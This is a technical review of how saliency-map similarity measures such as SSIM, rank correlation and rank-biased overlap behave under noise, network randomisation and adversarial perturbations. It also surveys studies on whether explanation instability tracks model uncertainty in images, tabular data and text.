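When maps contain negative scores, such as those from SHAP, structural similarity can also be very high or very low for the same kind of change. If (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (−1, 0, 0, 0), evidence for the class has turned into evidence against it, but the similarity is about 0.97 for maps scaled from −1 to 1, because both fractions in the formula are negative and their product is positive. If the window's mean is zero, as in (1, −1, 0, 0), the same reversal gives −0.99.

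### Why noisy maps look the most changed

SSIM entered the study of saliency maps largely through tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. The input stays the same, and a large change in the map is the desired result, because a map that barely changes cannot be explaining what the network learned.

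Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. But on the image classifier Inception v3, SSIM alone would not have separated Grad-CAM from Guided Backpropagation, because both methods' scores clustered near the top. Smooth maps that share large blank areas could produce this result, although Adebayo and colleagues do not test that explanation.

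Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest in each of 1,000 photographs, and measured how much the network's output for the class fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation identified important regions substantially better than plain gradients, even though it did worse in the randomisation test. They explain this partly with a theorem about SSIM.

The theorem takes the two maps' means as fixed and assumes that their covariance is not negative. The brightness fraction is then fixed too. For given variances, the absolute value of the other fraction is smallest when $\sigma_{AB} = 0$, where it equals

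$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The brightness fraction is at most 1 in absolute value, since $2|\mu_A\mu_B| \le \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$, so this expression is an upper bound on the minimum. With the variances of the moved spot, the bound is 0.0009/0.3759, or about 0.002. Statistically independent random maps have zero covariance, so they minimise the expected absolute SSIM even though they contain no information about the network.

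The moved spot's score of −0.33 is consistent with this, because its covariance is negative and the theorem concerns absolute values. On the distortion scale, independent noise scores near 1, far above the 0.13 for a map whose focus moved against a blank background.

A noisy saliency method can therefore look very sensitive to a change in the network when much of the difference between its maps is noise. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and squared error, so switching to either one doesn't solve the problem. They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should keep some resemblance to the original. In their view, a similarity score can show whether randomisation changed a map but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass this test.

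The same caution applies when researchers perturb the input. A higher average distortion for gradient maps than for Grad-CAM does not make gradient maps the better indicator of uncertainty, because if their distortion is close to 1 for confident decisions, it may have little room to rise for uncertain ones. It is safer to compare many inputs using a single method, provided the method isn't much noisier on some inputs than others.

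### What counts as a low score?

Researchers have chosen very different reference values. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared the saliency maps that separately trained networks produced for chest radiographs. They used 0.5 as a low baseline, reasoning that SSIM runs from 0 to 1 and that 0.5 is the midpoint between similar and dissimilar. But SSIM can be negative, and a midpoint is a meaningful baseline only if unrelated maps score near it.

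Structural similarity (SSIM) averages close to zero when one or both maps are random. Adebayo and colleagues measured an average of 0.00027 between gradient maps and random ones, using a window 5 pixels wide. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) used a 7-pixel window and found averages of 0.014 and 0.037 for pairs of random maps, depending on how the values were drawn. Compared with these averages, an SSIM of 0.4 indicates considerable similarity. But if the background is mostly blank, SSIM can still be 0.87 when the focus has shifted completely.

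Arun and colleagues also compared each method with a network trained to outline the abnormality directly. For collapsed lungs, the outlines from two such networks had an SSIM of 0.976. The true outlines are relatively small, so windows that are blank in both outlines probably account for much of this agreement.

For their own randomisation test, they used a more informative reference, the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps made by the same method for different radiographs. A map passed if randomising the network changed it more than switching to another patient would have. This reference accounts for the blank areas and typical layout that a method's maps share. Guided Backpropagation passed on both of their datasets, although it had failed on everyday photographs in the work of Adebayo and colleagues. The two studies used different images and different criteria, so we can't tell which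 difference changed the result.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, count a map as changed if its SSIM with the original falls below 0.99. They define sensitivity as 1 − SSIM, the same formula as attention distortion. The 0.99 threshold comes from a scale that links SSIM to people's ratings of image quality, on which 0.99 and above is "excellent", 0.5 to 0.88 is "poor" and anything lower is "bad". Those ratings concern visible damage to pictures, and nobody rated whether a heatmap still pointed to the same object.

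The two thresholds lead to opposite conclusions about the map with 90 blank windows, because its score of 0.87 is well above 0.5 and well below 0.99. The stricter threshold suits Sriram and Conati's purpose of detecting any change at all, but it would also count the dimmed spot as a change. They also apply the corresponding sensitivity threshold of 0.01 to the average over a whole dataset. If 99 maps stayed identical and one had an SSIM of 0, the average sensitivity would be exactly 0.01, and the method would count as sensitive.

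### Other ways to compare two maps

Spearman correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the ranks. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common. A third alternative divides each map into cells, makes a histogram of the directions and strengths of the edges in each cell, and correlates the histograms.

| Measure | Moved spot | Dimmed spot | What it ignores |
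|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.33 | 0.64 | How far a spot has moved, once it leaves the window |
| Spearman correlation | −0.33 | 1 | The size of the scores and the layout of the pixels |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | Pixels outside the top k, and order within it |
| Correlation of gradient histograms | Too few pixels | Too few pixels | Flat areas, and where an edge lies within its cell |

Spearman correlation gives faint pixels as much weight as bright ones. Suppose a map has 100 pixels. The ten brightest keep their scores, and the other 90, all below 0.005, change order at random. The correlation falls to about 0.27 on average, even though the important pixels haven't changed. The top-10 overlap is still 1, and SSIM stays near 1 because the constants in its formula outweigh such small differences.

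Researchers can also take absolute values before ranking the pixels, so that the measure ignores signs. This choice changed the result for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of Inception v3, the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once. The maps still scored as similar on absolute rank correlation, SSIM and gradient histograms, because they kept the outline of the object in the photograph. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise reports a Spearman correlation near zero once the last layer is randomised.

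Top-$k$ overlap comes closest to the everyday idea of focus, but it depends heavily on $k$ and on the shape of the bright area. If a 10-by-10 square of bright pixels moves sideways by one pixel, the top-100 overlap is still 90%, but if a single bright pixel moves the same distance, the top-1 overlap is zero.

Gradient histograms are a poor way to compare maps from LIME, which gives every pixel in a patch the same score. Huber and colleagues randomised networks that play Atari games and found that LIME's maps remained very similar by this measure, though not by SSIM or Spearman correlation. They think this is probably because LIME divided the image into the same patches each time, so the edges between patches stayed in the same place while the patches' scores changed.

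One measure can show a map becoming more similar to the original while another shows it becoming less similar. NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, a notebook from the makers of an image-perturbation software package, computes maps for two small photographs at three strengths of blur. For a picture of a ship, increasing the blur from the weakest to the middle setting lowered the correlation with the original map from 0.50 to 0.36, which indicates less similarity, but also lowered the squared difference from 1.12 to 0.85, which indicates more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a milder discrepancy after randomising the classification layer of an image transformer, with the maps more alike by Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, than by rank correlation.

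### What a study needs to report

Venkataramanan and colleagues call SSIM a "bendable ruler" because popular implementations differ in their windows, in whether they shrink large images first, and in how they treat borders. FFmpeg, a video program, uses windows of 8 by 8 pixels and moves them 4 pixels at a time. The Python library scikit-image extends the image past its edges by reflection, while several other programs discard every window that crosses an edge.

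The size of the map relative to the window can reverse the sign of the result. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth ramp from dark to light with its mirror image. The part of the score that measures pattern is 0.86 when the images are 256 pixels wide, −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16. At 256 pixels, the slope inside each window is so gentle that the constants in the formula largely determine the score.

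This problem can affect Grad-CAM. When VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid is stretched over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell becomes 16 pixels wide, so an 11-pixel window is narrower than one cell and mostly covers gradual changes in value. On the original grid, the same window would cover most of the map and fit in only 16 positions.

A wrong value of $L$ can distort the score even more. If the maps run from 0 to 1 but the software uses $L = 255$, $C_2$ is 58.5 instead of 0.0009, and the moved spot scores 0.99 instead of −0.33.

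A reader can therefore interpret an SSIM value only if the study reports:

- the saliency method, the class it explains in each map, and whether the predicted label changed
- the type and strength of the perturbation
- how the researchers rescaled the maps, and whether they kept, removed or took the absolute value of negative scores
- the resolution of the maps at the moment of comparison
- the software, the window's size and weighting, the value of $L$ and the treatment of borders
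- the share of windows that are blank in both maps, and whether the average includes them
- the SSIM of maps from unrelated inputs and, for methods that use random sampling, of repeated runs on the same input

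## How much do saliency maps change when the input is perturbed?

Saliency maps can change a great deal when an attacker alters each pixel by no more than two grey levels out of 255, even if the predicted label stays the same. How much they change depends on the saliency method, the perturbation and the network. Most of the experiments track the label but not the network's confidence, which makes it harder to tell whether the network's uncertainty changed along with the map.

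### Class activation maps under noise

In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) tested Grad-CAM and five related methods. All six combine the feature maps of a late layer, but in different ways. For example, Grad-CAM++ uses second-order gradients, while Eigen-CAM takes the main component of the feature maps and ignores the class. They tested the methods on ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception v3 and a vision transformer (ViT), using 1,000 images from each of five datasets, whose subjects ranged from pets to skin lesions. The perturbations included Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.0005 to 0.01, blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks.

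Instead of SSIM, Sarkar and colleagues compare rankings of regions. They divide the original image into patches of similar pixels, average the map within each patch, and rank the patches before and after the perturbation. Rank-biased overlap then compares the two rankings, $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}, \qquad p = 0.9$$

The fraction is the share of patches that appear in both top-$d$ lists. Swapping the top two patches lowers the score by 0.1, while swapping the fifth and sixth lowers it by only 0.013.

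From these overlaps they calculate two quantities. Consistency is the median overlap among images whose predicted class stayed the same. Responsiveness is the AUROC of a simple classifier that uses the overlap to tell whether the class changed. The robustness score multiplies the two. These are the scores for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs:

| Method | Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 | Motion blur, ResNet-50 | Adversarial attack, ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise, ViT |
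|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.468 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.344 | 0.336 | 0.332 | 0.368 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.224 | 0.258 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.236 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.232 |

Taken at face value, the scores depend most on the saliency method. Grad-CAM++ scores about twice as high as Ablation-CAM. Switching from noise to blur or an attack changes each score by about 0.01, and switching from ResNet-50 to the transformer adds 0.02 to 0.05.

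But the robustness score does not measure distortion. A method whose map never changed would have a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, which is chance, giving it a score of 0.5, higher than any in the table.

Eigen-CAM's scores are also hard to reconcile with Sarkar and colleagues' description of its maps as almost invariant under noise. A classifier trained on the overlap should reach an AUROC of at least about 0.5, so Eigen-CAM's score of 0.215 implies a consistency of at most 0.43. At the lowest noise level, it scores 0.650, which requires a consistency of at least 0.65. Sarkar and colleagues blame poor responsiveness for the drop to 0.215 at higher noise, but if consistency had stayed at 0.65 or above, responsiveness would have had to fall to 0.33 or below, well under chance.

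The results for different noise strengths raise further doubts. The medium and high settings have identical scores for every method and every perturbation, even though JPEG quality falls from 50 to 10 between them. Poisson noise has no strength setting, but its "low" scores differ from its "medium" ones. The weakest motion blur uses a kernel one pixel wide, which leaves an image unchanged, so neither the maps nor the predictions should change, but the reported scores range from 0.228 to 0.640.

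The study's most useful contribution is its design, which separates images whose predicted class changed from those whose predicted class did not. Its scores are weak evidence about how much maps change or how distortion grows with noise. They also don't show whether distortion varies with confidence, because an image whose class probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51 keeps the same predicted class and so counts as unchanged.

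### Ten methods on medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues directly report the similarity between saliency maps in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They trained eight networks on retinal scans, chest X-rays of children and photographs of skin lesions, and tested ten saliency methods, eight for convolutional networks and two for transformers.

Their adversarial attack tries to lower the importance of the pixels that mattered most in the original map. If $P$ is the set of those pixels, $I(x')_i$ the importance of pixel $i$ in the altered image $x'$, and $y$ the original label, the attack minimises

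$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} I(x')_i + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x', y), \qquad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The second term penalises lowering the probability of the original label. The attack takes up to 100 gradient steps, pulling the image back within the limit $\varepsilon$ (2/255 by default) after each one, and keeps the best version that still has the original label. Repetto and colleagues attacked 100 images per method.

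They compare maps using three measures: SSIM, the ordinary distance between pixel values, and a new measure called convolution density agreement. The new measure averages each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, divides each map by its total, and subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, from 1. Uniform dimming doesn't affect the score, so the dimmed spot from the earlier SSIM example would score 1. A bright spot that moves one pixel sideways would score 0.67, because the smoothed spots before and after the move share six of their nine pixels. If it moved three pixels or more, it would score 0.

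For ResNet-50 on the skin images, the averages were:

| Method | Agreement after attack | SSIM after attack | SSIM after lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| FinerCAM | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Plain gradient | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
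| Input × gradient | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, and FinerCAM contrasts the chosen class with similar classes. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the network's output with respect to that pixel.

The attack kept the predicted label fixed by design, so label switches cannot explain these changes. This supports Ghorbani and colleagues' argument that a map can shift because of the network's local sensitivity. However, the label's probability could still rise or fall, and the averages do not relate a map's distortion to that change.

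The plain gradient looks fairly stable by agreement (0.75) but very unstable by SSIM (0.29). Repetto and colleagues conclude that the overall structure of its maps often survives. This may be too generous, since diffuse noise also scores well on agreement. If the pixels of two maps are independent random values from an exponential distribution, the agreement formula gives an average of about 0.72 before smoothing, and smoothing raises it. Real gradient maps have more structure than this, but without agreement scores for unrelated maps, 0.75 is not good evidence that the focus stayed in place.

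Reducing the contrast of the skin images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy only from 0.91 to 0.90, while the SSIM of the plain gradient fell to 0.36. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were much steadier, at 0.92 and 0.95. Because accuracy barely changed, widespread label switching is unlikely to explain such different results, although some labels may have changed.

Compression and speckle noise also changed many decisions. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped to 0.77 after JPEG compression and 0.73 after speckle noise, so at least 14% and 18% of images, respectively, went from a right answer to a wrong one. Grad-CAM's SSIM was 0.71 after compression and 0.68 after speckle noise, but these averages include both images whose label changed and images whose label did not. They therefore do not show how much the maps would change if the label were fixed.

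The two transformer methods were AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the attention layers, and LibraGrad, which modifies the gradients and feeds them into Grad-CAM++. On the skin images, their results for ViT were:

| Perturbation | AttnLRP: agreement | AttnLRP: SSIM | LibraGrad: agreement | LibraGrad: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, label fixed | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

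AttnLRP was almost unaffected by the attack but changed substantially after compression. This is possible because the attack changed each pixel by at most two grey levels, while compression had no such limit and also lowered the network's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.80. After compression, AttnLRP was more stable than LibraGrad by SSIM but less stable by agreement.

Repetto and colleagues also raised the limit on the attack from 1/255 to 16/255 for SmoothGrad and AttnLRP. Similarity to the original maps generally fell as the limit rose. A map that changes little under one attack may still be unstable, because a different search might have found an input change of the same size that alters the map more.

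### Attention maps in a noisy car

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in a moving car. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, they introduced a small steering controller whose wiring is inspired by a worm's nervous system. It has 19 control neurons and 253 connections, which turn 32 features from convolutional layers into steering commands. They compared it with a larger convolutional network and with two other recurrent networks, which carry over information from earlier frames.

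For the noisy drives, they added Gaussian noise with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the camera images. Even the weakest noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about three times that of the strongest Gaussian noise in Sarkar and colleagues' experiments. The small controller's VisualBackProp maps stayed the most similar between clean and noisy frames, as measured by SSIM.

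The driving also changed under disturbances. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had the best results on recorded drives but failed to steer properly when disturbed. The networks produced a steering command instead of class probabilities, so there was no confidence score to compare with the maps.

This experiment compares controllers, so it cannot show that a controller was less certain on frames with more distorted maps. Because VisualBackProp uses nothing after the convolutional layers, the 19 control neurons can affect its maps only by influencing how those layers develop during training.

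### Why the choice of class matters

An attacker can shift the saliency map for one class without shifting the map for another. For example, suppose a network takes a weighted sum of two feature maps, each with four cells. The first responds to a dog's face and has a weight of 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "plane". The second responds to a different pattern and has a weight of 0 for "dog" and 1 for "plane". For the original photograph, the first feature map is (4, 0, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 0, 0).

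Suppose altering a few pixels in the corner creates the second pattern there, so the second feature map becomes (0, 0, 0, 6). The unscaled map for "dog" is still (4, 0, 0, 0), but the map for "plane" changes from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0, 6). If each class score is the average of its map, the score for "dog" stays at 1 while the score for "plane" rises from 0.5 to 2. The decision switches from "dog" (probability 0.62) to "plane" (probability 0.73).

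After dividing each map by its largest value, a researcher would find:

| Class of the map | Original | After the change | Distortion (1 − SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" in both | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| "Plane" in both | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| Predicted class each time | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |

The same adversarial perturbation can distort a saliency map a great deal or not at all, depending on which class the map is computed for. Researchers can use a map for the true class to check whether the original evidence is still there, and one for the adversarial class to see where the new evidence came from.

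In this example, the network is more confident in its wrong answer than it was in its right one. Checking for low confidence would not have flagged the altered image, but a shift in the saliency map for the predicted class might have, if the researcher had the original photograph for comparison.

Eigen-CAM doesn't require choosing a class. In Sarkar and colleagues' examples, its maps look nearly the same whether or not the prediction changed, while Grad-CAM's maps visibly shift. This stability may simply mean that Eigen-CAM's maps don't reflect the change in the decision.

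### Finding the range in which a map stays stable

Experiments show only how a saliency map responds to the perturbations that were tested. Formal verification instead looks for a range of perturbations within which the map is guaranteed to stay close to the original. These are usually semantic perturbations, which have a simple visual interpretation, such as making the whole image brighter. The researcher sets a limit on how much the map may change, and the method searches for how large the perturbation can get before the map exceeds that limit.

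This is possible for gradient maps of ReLU networks because such a network is linear wherever the same units are active. Take a network with two input pixels and the logit

$$z = 2\max(0, a) + 3\max(0, b - 0.6) - 0.6$$

For the image $(a, b) = (0.5, 0.4)$, only the first unit is active, so the gradient map is (2, 0). If we add a brightness change $\beta$ to both pixels, the second unit switches on at $\beta = 0.2$, when pixel $b$ reaches 0.6. The gradient map then changes to (2, 3), and its peak moves from pixel $a$ to pixel $b$. In the other direction, pixel $b$ reaches black at $\beta = -0.4$, before the first unit would switch off at −0.5. The map is therefore constant from −0.4 to 0.2, which we can establish without testing every brightness in between.

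The label has a different range. The logit reaches zero at $\beta = -0.2$, so the decision changes there:

| Brightness change | Gradient map | Probability of "yes" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | (2, 0) | 0.45 | No |
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.3 | (2, 3) | 0.79 | Yes |

Darkening the image changes the network's decision but not the saliency map, while brightening it shifts the map as the network becomes more confident. A verifier therefore has to find both the range of brightness changes over which the label is stable and the range over which the map is stable. Both are stable only between −0.2 and 0.2.

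With two perturbations at once, such as brightness and a dark patch of variable strength, the range becomes an area. Each unit that switches on or off adds a boundary, and a large network has so many units that checking every piece takes a lot of computation. A program can reduce this by following only the outer edge of the stable area.

Some perturbations should move the map. If the photograph shifts ten pixels to the right, a faithful map should shift with it, so the verifier has to compare the new map with a shifted copy of the old one. The guarantee holds only for the image, saliency method and kinds of perturbation that the verifier covered. For example, a map that is stable over a wide range of brightness changes could still change when noise is added to the same image.

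### Method, perturbation or network?

The skin-lesion results of Repetto and colleagues make it possible to vary one factor at a time. These are the SSIM averages for two methods on four convolutional networks:

| Method and network | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
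| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad, DenseNet-121 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad, VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad, ConvNeXt | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The SSIM of Grad-CAM maps depends more on the choice of perturbation than on the network. It varies by 0.27 to 0.47 across the four perturbations within a single network, and by 0.20 to 0.32 across the networks for a single perturbation. The choice of perturbation has little effect on the SSIM of SmoothGrad maps, which varies by at most 0.08 within a network but by 0.21 to 0.23 between networks.

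SmoothGrad's flat results might come from the method itself. It adds random noise to copies of the image, so two runs on the same image can differ. If two runs on an unaltered skin image also produced maps with an SSIM of about 0.62 for ResNet-50, most of the distortion in that row would not come from the attack, compression or noise being tested.

The choice of network also has a substantial effect, but which networks have the most stable maps depends on the saliency method. ConvNeXt has the least stable Grad-CAM maps and some of the most stable SmoothGrad maps. It was also the most accurate of the four networks on the original skin images, with an accuracy of 0.93, and lowering the contrast did not reduce its accuracy. Its low Grad-CAM similarity of 0.60 in the contrast test is therefore poor evidence that the network had become unreliable.

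These results rule out a universal threshold, such as treating any map with an SSIM below 0.7 as a sign of uncertainty. Under JPEG compression, that threshold would flag ResNet-50's average SmoothGrad map but not its average Grad-CAM map. The results do not support assigning a fixed share of distortion to each factor, because they cover one dataset and one measure, and SSIM responds differently to smooth and noisy maps.

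Even with all three factors fixed, map distortion varies considerably between images. Under the attack, the SSIM of ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.22. If distortion carries information about individual decisions, that information must come from this variation.

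## Are saliency maps less stable when the network is uncertain?

On tabular data, explanations tend to be less stable where a model is uncertain, but the strength of the link varies with the dataset and the explanation method. There is much less evidence for text and images. For tabular data, a saliency map is a short list with one score per column, so researchers usually measure its stability by comparing column rankings instead of using SSIM.

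### A strong correlation across noise levels

Mikriukov and colleagues report the strongest link. They used four tabular datasets, covering wine quality, seven varieties of dry bean, two of rice, and protein locations in *E. coli* cells. On each, they trained logistic regression, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), a small neural network, and two gradient-boosting models (which add up the outputs of many small trees). They explained the predictions with SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, and a version of Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input.

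Mikriukov and colleagues measured uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across several versions of a model. A random forest already contains these versions, since each of its 100 trees makes its own prediction. For the neural network, they used 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout, and for logistic regression, 20 copies trained on resampled data. For the boosting models, which have no estimate of their own that is quick to compute, they used the variance of a separate random forest. They warn that this substitute may be unreliable where the two models have different decision boundaries.

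To measure stability, they perturbed up to 100 test rows, for example by adding noise or removing values. They ranked each row's features by absolute importance before and after the perturbation and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Four features make six pairs, so swapping two features that are next to each other in the ranking gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

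They then calculated the mean uncertainty and mean tau at each perturbation strength, and correlated the two means across strengths. In nearly all settings the correlation was strongly negative, which they define as below −0.6. It was weaker on the small *E. coli* dataset, and it often stayed above −0.6 when the perturbation shuffled values between rows.

Each of these correlations rests on at most seven pairs of averages, and on only three for one adversarial attack. Stronger noise usually raises uncertainty and disturbs explanations, so the averages can line up perfectly even if the more uncertain rows have the steadier explanations. Here is an invented example with two rows, A and B:

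| Noise | Uncertainty of A | Uncertainty of B | Mean | Stability of A | Stability of B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Strong | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The correlation between the means is −1, yet at every noise level B is more uncertain than A and has the more stable explanation.

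### Sorting individual predictions by uncertainty

A second experiment by Mikriukov and colleagues avoids this problem. They sorted the test rows for wine, bean and rice by the random forest's uncertainty before any perturbation, split them into thirds, and drew 50 rows from each third. They then added weak noise to each row ten times and averaged the tau of its SHAP rankings. On all three datasets and at all three noise levels, stability fell from the least uncertain third to the most uncertain, which had by far the least stable explanations.

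Changes in the predicted class cannot explain all of this, even though the SHAP scores were computed for the predicted class each time. The wine and rice datasets have two classes, so a change of class reverses the sign of every SHAP score but leaves the ranking by absolute value the same. The bean dataset has seven classes, so a change there could have reordered the features.

The experiment may not isolate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every tree votes either 0 or 1, and a share $p$ of the trees votes for the class. The variance across trees is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for a split of 99 to 1. With two classes, this variance rises as the forest's confidence falls, whatever the source of the uncertainty. The trees in this forest are up to 15 levels deep, so their votes may be close to 0 or 1. The forest's mean variance was also ten times higher for wine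 than for bean, even though Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about wine to subjective quality labels, which are a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

A random forest is not a neural network, either. For the neural network, the evidence comes from a test in which they discarded the most uncertain predictions and measured the mean tau of the rest:

| Model and method | Dataset | All predictions | Least uncertain half | Least uncertain 30% |
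|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.797 |
| Random forest, SHAP | Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| Random forest, SHAP | Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.976 |
| Neural network, LIME | Wine | 0.747 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
| Neural network, LIME | Bean | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| Neural network, LIME | Rice | 0.751 | 0.811 | 0.828 |

On the wine data, discarding the neural network's uncertain predictions made the remaining explanations slightly less stable. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that uncertainty can separate stable from unstable explanations only if it differs enough between inputs. Relative to its mean, the network's uncertainty varied about half as much on the wine data as on the bean data. The gains in the other rows are partly due to the design, which pools ten noise levels and measures uncertainty after adding the noise. Discarding uncertain predictions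 therefore also discards many of the noisiest copies.

They also tested whether SHAP had found the features that matter by replacing the highest-ranked ones with typical values. The model's log-odds changed much more for predictions with low uncertainty, and they conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are less faithful. Some of this difference may be arithmetic. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and 0.99 to 4.6, so the log-odds of a confident prediction usually have further to fall.

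### Confident predictions with unstable explanations

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each input and generally found more variation for uncertain predictions, but they also found plenty for confident ones. Each run drew a new set of 100 background rows, which SHAP uses to fill in the features it treats as unknown. Their datasets cover income, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk, and their five types of model include two neural networks.

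The baseline for a large difference between two runs came from pairs of rankings made by randomly disturbing a shared order. The explanations of some confident predictions differed at least as much as these random pairs. However, the baseline is easy to exceed when only the three most important features are compared. The distance between two top-three sets is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features. On the German Credit dataset, the baseline was 0.298 and replacing a single feature gives a distance of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so any change in which features are in the top three exceeds it.

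Some of the changes were still large. For one German loan applicant, a transformer predicted a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, and one feature, the number of existing credits, ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. For the median applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

Such cases were common on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers of whom 6.7% fell seriously behind on payments. With the transformer, the top feature changed at least once in five runs for 67.7% of the borrowers tested. If the average predicted probability of falling behind was also about 6.7%, then at most 17% of borrowers had a probability of 0.4 or higher, and at least half had both a probability below 0.4 and a top feature that changed between runs.

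When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of background rows from 100 to 1,600, the share of run pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% to 19%. The transformer and its confidence for each borrower did not change.

### Text, and agreement with human readers

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) examined whether saliency maps agree less with human annotations when the model is uncertain. They fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, to classify film reviews (SST-2), tweets (SemEval) and hate speech (HateXplain). Human annotators had marked the important words in the test texts. The researchers altered between 5% and 95% of the words in each text, for example by adding typing errors, substituting synonyms or masking words, and computed saliency maps with four gradient-based methods.

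They measured agreement by mean average precision, which is high when the words that people marked come first in the map's ranking. They then correlated agreement with uncertainty for individual texts, using only those that the model classified correctly. These are the ranges across models and saliency methods when the uncertainty estimate is the entropy under Monte Carlo dropout:

| Dataset | Annotated texts | Original texts only | Including altered texts |
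|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62 | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
| SemEval | 1,659 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| HateXplain | 1,142 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

A negative correlation means that maps agree less with people when the model is uncertain. Only SST-2 shows this pattern, and 62 texts are too few to estimate a weak correlation precisely.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the positive correlations come from training on noisy text, such as tweets, which may help a model identify the important words even when its uncertainty is high. They also observe that some kinds of noise lowered uncertainty on HateXplain while degrading the maps. But the correlation on HateXplain was already positive for the original texts, so added noise cannot fully explain it.

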